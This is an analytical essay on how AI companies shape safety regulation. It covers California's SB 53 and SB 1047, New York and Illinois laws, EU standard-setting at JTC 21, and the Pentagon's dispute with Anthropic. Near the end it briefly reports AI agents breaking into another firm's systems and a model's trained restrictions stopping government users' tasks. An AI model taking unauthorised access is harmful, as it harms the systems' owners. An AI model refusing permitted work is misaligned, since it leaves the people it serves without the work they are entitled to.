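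Anthropic's rewrite also shows a gap in California's SB 53. The state enforces only the framework that a company adopts to comply with the law, so a company can make more ambitious promises in another document and withdraw them when it likes. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

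### The stricter bill that California rejected

A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stronger bill also written by Senator Scott Wiener. The vote was 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The details of SB 1047 come from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

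| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models exceed a compute threshold and a cost threshold, usually $100 million | Those above a compute threshold, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety document | Must set out protections that meet a duty of reasonable care | Must describe the company's approach to ten topics |
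| Dangerous models | No release, or ordinary internal use, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its models | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the company describes how it uses third parties |
| Public body | Nine-member board approves audit rules and safety guidance | No board; the state emergency office receives reports |
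| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
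| Data centres | Must check customers who buy enough compute to train a covered model | No requirement |

SB 53 adds a few requirements, such as regular reports to the state on the risks of models that a company uses internally. But the biggest difference is that it omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, so a company complies mainly by following its own safety document. Under SB 1047, a company could have followed its document perfectly and still broken the law, because a court could have found the document inadequate.

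Even SB 1047 would have given company practice some legal weight. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered whether the developer's safety protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers.

Industry lobbying over SB 1047 is well documented, but its effect on Newsom's veto isn't. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz publicly opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom said he vetoed it because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

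Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this may have encouraged Wiener to try again. The report also recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). SB 53 has none, so the experts' advice alone does not explain why the bill was trimmed, and the companies may have played a part. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists audits and a "kill switch" among the earlier proposals that the final law left out.

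The companies didn't sponsor SB 53 either. The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. The safety framework therefore looks more like a shared idea than a product of capture, since campaigners and at least one leading company wanted it. By contrast, supporters of stricter regulation asked for the ban on dangerous releases, the compulsory auditor and the supervisory board, but much of the industry fought the bill that contained them, and none became law in California. If capture happened, it affected who judges safety and what follows from that judgment.

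### New York and Illinois follow

When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's, and then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Alex Bores.

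*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed her changes after lobbying by the technology industry. Hochul gave a different reason, though both explanations could be true. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

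The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. California's weak law had become a way to cut back New York's stronger one, though New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office, funded by the large developers, that can add reporting requirements.

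Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, closely follows the other two laws (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026) but adds an annual independent audit. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

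The support of OpenAI and Anthropic counts against the simplest version of the capture story, in which companies resist every outside check. But the audits, which don't start until 2028, are mild because they check only whether a company has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework fully, have the evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky.

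Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers operate in all of them. An OpenAI representative had anticipated this in April 2026, telling Illinois senators that matching state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

### OpenAI's plan for a federal law

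In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation. Khan (2026) reviews it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism," Congress would adopt the common core of the three state laws and then stop states from regulating the same risks. The blueprint goes beyond those laws by proposing that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release.

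CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan notes that this would make the requirement weakest when the agency was busiest. Khan also warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but the federal tests and the auditors to run them could take years to put in place, and there might be no working rules in the meantime.

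Khan's more interesting objection is that CAISI would develop its measurement methods with the companies, partly from data they supply. Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan, because a neutral law has little content until somebody decides what score counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that companies must contribute, since they have most of the expertise, but wants the public body to have the final say over the text.

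Eight days after OpenAI made its proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. If Anthropic wrote the first draft instead of OpenAI, the consequence would change from a published disagreement to a ban, so under the replacement test it matters which company writes it.

### What is the evidence of capture?

The most careful early study is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

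They counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence as important:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

One interviewee said that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. Another suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, to avoid new costs while forcing competitors to adopt the same practices. This second suggestion fairly describes part of SB 53, which passed more than a year later.

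But most interviewees did not think that US policy had been captured. They also worried more about weak rules than about strict rules designed to keep out competitors, which came up in only three interviews. The interviewers showed people a list of channels before asking which mattered, so the list may have prompted some answers. The number of people who mentioned a channel also doesn't measure how much that channel changed policy.

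Some researchers have since become more alarmed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. Spending on lobbying has also grown. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. In the EU, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying over technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

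Companies and investors are also spending on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and chose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. This spending looks more like compulsory power than agenda-setting does, since a politician who sponsors a safety bill can now expect a well-funded opponent. But donors are funding both sides, so their spending doesn't all favor the same standard.

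*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies, whose work AI threatens, could also capture a central regulator. This is a good reason to be careful about who influences a new agency, but it doesn't address the concern in most of Wei and colleagues' interviews that companies would get rules that were too weak.

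### Trust but verify

The best defence of SB 53 starts from the fact that AI changes quickly and companies know far more about their models than any legislature does. A detailed test written into law now may soon measure the wrong thing, but people may get hurt if lawmakers wait for certainty. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that laws like SB 53 can avoid both problems. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. Later laws can then draw on that evidence.

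This is a serious argument, and company frameworks are probably better first drafts than most legislators could have written in 2023. But SB 53 relies much more on companies' own reports than on independent checks. California's emergency office receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, but the law gives it no power to inspect a model and provides no auditor to do so. Companies can also remove trade secrets from what they publish. If a company misjudges a danger, the state may have to rely on an employee to report it.

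Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it hears about serious incidents. They also point out that the state still has important choices to make, including how detailed the frameworks must be. Few people can help with those choices. One of the report's contributors has since joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

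## Who writes the formal technical standards?

California lets AI companies write their own safety rules and then holds them to what they wrote. The EU planned something different for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Its AI Act says that the risk remaining after a company applies its safeguards must be "acceptable", but leaves the details of what that means to harmonised standards.

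Members of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, write the standards. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. ISO and IEC run a similar international committee, SC 42, and JTC 21 often starts from its texts.

Harmonised standards have traditionally dealt with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire, which a laboratory can test. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of the committee by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites two academics who say that the AI Act is the first law to use these standards for fundamental rights. Laboratory tests can't determine how much discrimination is acceptable.

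### How a draft becomes a standard

The European Commission starts the process by requesting standards on particular subjects. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It left out ETSI, a third European standards body, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had gained the most influence there.

Working groups of experts write the drafts. Experts usually join through a national standards body, which charges its members a fee. They typically pay for their own travel and hotels too, and nobody pays them for their time unless an employer does.

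A draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, which gives institutional power to organisations that already have a policy to submit. Suppose a group needs a clause on how often a person must check an AI system's decisions to reject job applicants. A large supplier of hiring software already checks one decision in a hundred under its internal policy, so it submits that policy. A trade union might prefer one in five, but it must first find someone with time to write a proposal and defend it over many meetings. Until then, the group discusses the supplier's text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that those who already have a policy "can set the frame".

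The working groups decide by consensus, which favours organisations that can send many people. A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries say much the same thing, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Fewer people also do the work than are listed as members. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five did the writing.

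A finished draft goes out for a public enquiry, in which anybody can comment through a national body. The national bodies then normally vote formally, each taking a position agreed in its own "mirror committee" on AI. A company that has already persuaded several mirror committees has much less to do at the European meeting. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups also have a place under EU law, and can speak but not vote.

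A harmonised standard has legal effect only once the European Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. In February 2026 the Commission explained its role to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials followed JTC 21 as observers, without voting or drafting standards. The Commission said it could refuse a standard that didn't fit the law, but couldn't interfere with the technical content of one that did.

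That division is hard to maintain when the technical content includes how much bias is too much.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else was there. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21, and added some whom others had described as members. It found 143:

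| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. More than half were European, but most European firms had only one person on the list.

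The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership, which seems too confident because a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise committee work on LinkedIn.

In March 2025, JTC 21's group on inclusiveness sent a questionnaire to the committee's experts. The European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of them, but two months earlier it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts replied or how they described themselves.

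Both counts could be roughly right if many consultants called themselves independent. Corporations make up 38% of the members on Corporate Europe Observatory's own list, so industry has a majority only if consultants are counted as industry. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who is paying them.

Some national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, and these figures are less open to dispute. In the UK, which still takes part in European standardisation, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. In France, industry had more than half the places and civil society had 4%. The membership of national committees also matters more than the headcount at JTC 21, because the national committees determine the votes.

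### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

A dispute over one international standard gives better evidence of the companies' influence than any headcount.

CEN and CENELEC have agreed with ISO and IEC to favour international standards where they meet European needs. A 2023 report found that 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international standards. Whoever writes the text at SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, therefore has an early advantage in shaping European standards.

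Little is public about SC 42. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia ran some of its working groups. Whoever runs a group decides whether it has reached consensus. The latest membership figures for ISO come from a 2004 study, which found that industry and consultants made up half of participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. The study is too old to be strong evidence about AI, but people who knew both SC 42 and the European committee said that large technology firms were more dominant at SC 42. The European consumer and worker organisations have no automatic right to attend SC 42, and going to both committees would roughly double their costs.

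A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on managing AI, and then became editor of the corresponding project at JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees said that US interests and large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use the existing text.

The main problem was the meaning of "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001 it means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects more women than men. A company considering risk to itself could decide not to fix the system if the repair would cost more than the likely lawsuits and lost sales. Under the AI Act, the harm to the women counts whether or not it costs the company anything. The expert said that the ISO definition would have let firms "balance off profit against human rights".

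The argument delayed the work for more than a year. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the law required. The European Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for this part of the Act.

The companies had a head start, but it didn't win them this point. If the Commission had been willing to accept any international standard, Europe might well have adopted a different idea of whose risk matters. Replacing the Microsoft editor with one from another company would probably have changed less, since the expert said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition until the European dispute. That suggests people there simply took the definition for granted.

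The head start may matter more where the law is less clear. At the time of the investigation, more than a third of the standards in development at JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those texts had a named editor, and six of the editors represented companies. The international texts also tend to contain recommendations instead of requirements, which the same expert attributed to industry lobbying. Recommendations can't be used to show compliance with the AI Act, so JTC 21 has to turn them into requirements or write its own.

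### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, and then a new deadline in August 2025. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 and the quality of the drafts both contributed to the delay. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of stalling to keep the work at ISO, but they were guessing at motives.

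In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. If a draft does well enough at the public enquiry, it now skips the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry wait for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. It still helps whoever shaped the draft, because companies may use a weak version for years even if a consumer group spots the weakness at the enquiry.

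In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the law by tying the start of its high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Anyone able to slow the standards committee could then have delayed the rules too. The final amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, instead sets fixed start dates of December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

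CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, controls and documents its work. A company could do all of this well and still produce a hiring tool that discriminates, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it announces that the standard "changes everything".

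The standards that deal more directly with substance are not finished yet. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went out for enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* listed the cybersecurity standard for publication in January 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says all the others were still in development.

According to the same briefing, the Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. Their developers are referred to the Code of Practice instead. So Europe's harmonised standards currently settle none of the five choices for frontier models.

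### Do companies' own documents fill the gap?

Companies preparing for the high-risk rules have to decide what "accuracy" or "human oversight" means before all the standards are ready. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that the companies' interpretations tend to become the working meaning of the law.

The argument is that a law makes a general demand and leaves the details to a standard, but the standard doesn't arrive, partly because engineers and lawyers use different vocabularies. The company then chooses its own definition and documents that it has met it. When the system later harms somebody, a court or regulator looking for a benchmark finds only the company's document.

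In one of the article's examples, a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud. Suppose the supplier's file says that the system may wrongly flag one honest claimant in twenty. When claimants sue the supplier, the court might ask whether it kept to the limit it had written, instead of whether that limit was acceptable.

The third step is the weakest, because the article names no court or regulator that has relied on a company's paperwork in this way. No court or regulator could have done so yet under the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which don't apply until December 2027.

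The real cases in the article support the earlier steps better. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Because there was no published limit on errors, nothing outside the agency forced it to stop early. The case shows how much harm a missing standard can do, but it doesn't show that a court accepted the agency's own view of an acceptable error rate.

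US law forbids unjustified racial and sexual disparities in hiring, and federal guidelines from 1978 explain how to measure them. The guidelines were designed for written aptitude tests and fit AI hiring tools badly, so employers are working out the missing details themselves. But a court would still have a public document to start from.

A Canadian bill on AI left its key definitions to later regulations. Industry, unions, campaigners and academics all complained that they couldn't judge rules nobody had written yet, and the bill died in 2025.

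Courts may well resist relying on a document that a company wrote about itself. Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with an agreed industry standard rarely settles an American technology case, so a company's own document should count for even less. Just Security also accepts that such documents may not survive review.

The argument is more convincing about what happens outside court. The AI Act lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves before sale. An official who later opens the file may have a hundred others to read and no published figure to compare the company's limit with. The limit could then stand because nobody has the time or the evidence to challenge it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) raises a related concern that wide discretion for companies, together with industry's role in standard-setting, could weaken the Act's limits on AI agents.

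A useful test for any rule, from Just Security, is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. California's SB 53 mostly fails this test because developers set their own thresholds. The EU's future standards could pass, but only if they contain actual limits rather than just procedures for choosing them.

### The case for private standards

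The best defence of leaving this work to private committees is that the alternatives are worse. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make this case for voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society develop by consensus, which they call a "second-best" option. Ideal rules would be democratic, expert, precise, quick to change and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. Democratic procedures take time, detailed rules go out of date, and the people who know most about a technology often have interests that differ from the public's. So it is unfair to reject private standards for falling short of an ideal that no institution can reach.

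Mueller and Yoo prefer private standards to ordinary regulation for four reasons. Firms can try out competing standards and keep what works. The people closest to the technology help write them. Committees can update them faster than a legislature can amend a law, and the same standard can apply in many countries. Mueller and Yoo accept that industry may capture the process, but think better-designed committees and government support can keep this under control.

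The Commission does need industry's technical knowledge, as it told the Ombudsman. The number of officials it could put on its 2025 review was small for the size of the job.

The claim about speed looks weaker after two missed deadlines. A defender could reply that JTC 21 is slow because its standards must satisfy the AI Act, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 was published in 2023, before the Act became law. But the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and a standard is easier to write quickly when it doesn't have to protect anyone in particular.

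Competition between standards may not help safety much either. A company can choose the cheaper of two safety standards, and the people it puts at risk may never learn that the other existed. Mueller and Yoo recognise the danger of a race to the bottom, but that danger is greater for safety standards than for the internet and mobile-phone standards they take as models.

Their comparison also leaves out many combinations of private standards and regulation, as they acknowledge. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a private committee did the drafting and a public body could reject the result. That combination probably did better than the committee would have alone.

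### Money, names and a public author

The most obvious remedy for unequal participation is to fund those who can't afford to take part, and the EU already does some of this. The European Commission reports average yearly grants of €1.37 million to the consumer organisation, €833,000 to the environmental one, €366,000 to the trade unions and €1.65 million to the small-business organisation. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers work on all standards, not just AI.

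EU funding has helped these organisations take part. The Commission says it covers most of their costs. The consumer organisation has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and the small-business organisation leads the group responsible for risk and quality management. But Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation described collecting feedback while attending meetings as a full-time job, and another non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents.

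More grants of the same kind wouldn't give these organisations a vote. Paying consumer and worker representatives to join the national committees might do more, since those committees have the votes and one of them has only two civil society members out of 89.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Smaller firms do need help, but a small maker of hiring software may want light requirements as much as Microsoft does, so including it is no substitute for including job applicants.

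A cheaper remedy is to publish who takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings, following the model of the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answered that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to leave out the conflict rule, but not to keep names secret. The Commission also objected that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

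The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, called the lack of public access significant because the finished standards become part of EU law. The final decision on the complaint, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), came on 25 November. It found no maladministration and said that the Commission does review standards meaningfully, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Publishing affiliations would let everyone see when seven national experts work for the same company, though it wouldn't change who can afford to attend.

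The most radical remedy is for the Commission to write the rules itself, which Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to do by issuing "common specifications" in place of deficient standards. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

With common specifications, companies would no longer write the first draft, but they would still have access to the drafters, which critics had already complained about with the Code of Practice. Still, EU law gives the public a right to request the Commission's documents, with some exceptions. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the minutes of a JTC 21 working group, the Commission said it didn't hold them.

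## What can a government force an AI company to accept?

The European Commission can reject a committee's standard, but it has no plans to write one itself. Three other governments have used more force, each exercising compulsory power over a different part of a standard. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its AI models, and punished the company when it refused. China writes much of the test that a public chatbot must pass. California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems.

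### The contract and its two limits

The fullest account of the Pentagon dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

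Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its ordinary one, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision. The policy was a small safety standard, since it listed uses for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". It was only a contract term, though, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the ban.

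In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's new platform, GenAI.mil. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

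Anthropic's two limits rested on different arguments. On weapons, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A more reliable model could in principle remove that objection. On surveillance, the company argued that the law didn't yet account for what AI can do. For example, an agency could lawfully hold millions of scattered records about where people shop, travel and worship. No human staff could read them all, but a model could turn them into a file on every citizen. If that broke no law, as it perhaps wouldn't, "all lawful uses" would permit it.

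### The ultimatum

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

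Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then ordered that no firm doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, the order would have barred a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

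Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 to keep hostile suppliers out of the military's national security systems. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, dates from 2018 and covers other agencies as well. Challenges under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier if they find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

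Anthropic won in California on 27 August and lost in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
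| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers covert attacks, and that a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't an adversary. She also found signs that the official reasons were a pretext. Anthropic had held a top-secret clearance while the same two limits were in force, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern about it before the ultimatum. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed the company couldn't access a model once the military had installed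 it, and the government dropped that argument.

The government also conceded that no statute let Hegseth bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the aim was to make a public example of a critic.

The majority in Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read section 4713 more broadly. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, and the majority's concern was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

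Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit noted that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority thought these problems gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that the President and the Secretary, rather than judges, must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

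Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the statute to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor is a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

Henderson's point is hard to answer. Suppose a company sells the army a mapping program licensed for 500 users, and the program blocks the 501st. The company is using its control over the product to deny access, which seems to be all that the majority's definitions require. A defender of the ruling could reply that officials must still show that exclusion is necessary, and that no sensible official would blacklist a map-maker over a user limit. But the same court says that judges should defer on national security, so the company's protection would depend mostly on the official's good sense.

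The courts split partly because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about the same events. According to the California record, the refused tasks came from a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. It was also undisputed in the California case that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation.

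Still, Katsas and Rao were reasonably worried about predictability. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A commander can't plan around a model that might refuse an order. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. If opacity were enough to justify excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to exclude its rivals too.

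On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records describe different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

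### Who may limit military use?

The cases were about what the government could do to a supplier that refused its terms, beyond replacing it. Neither court said that Anthropic could decide how the military uses AI. Even Lin, who ruled for the company on almost everything, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic accepted this and repeatedly offered to help with the change.

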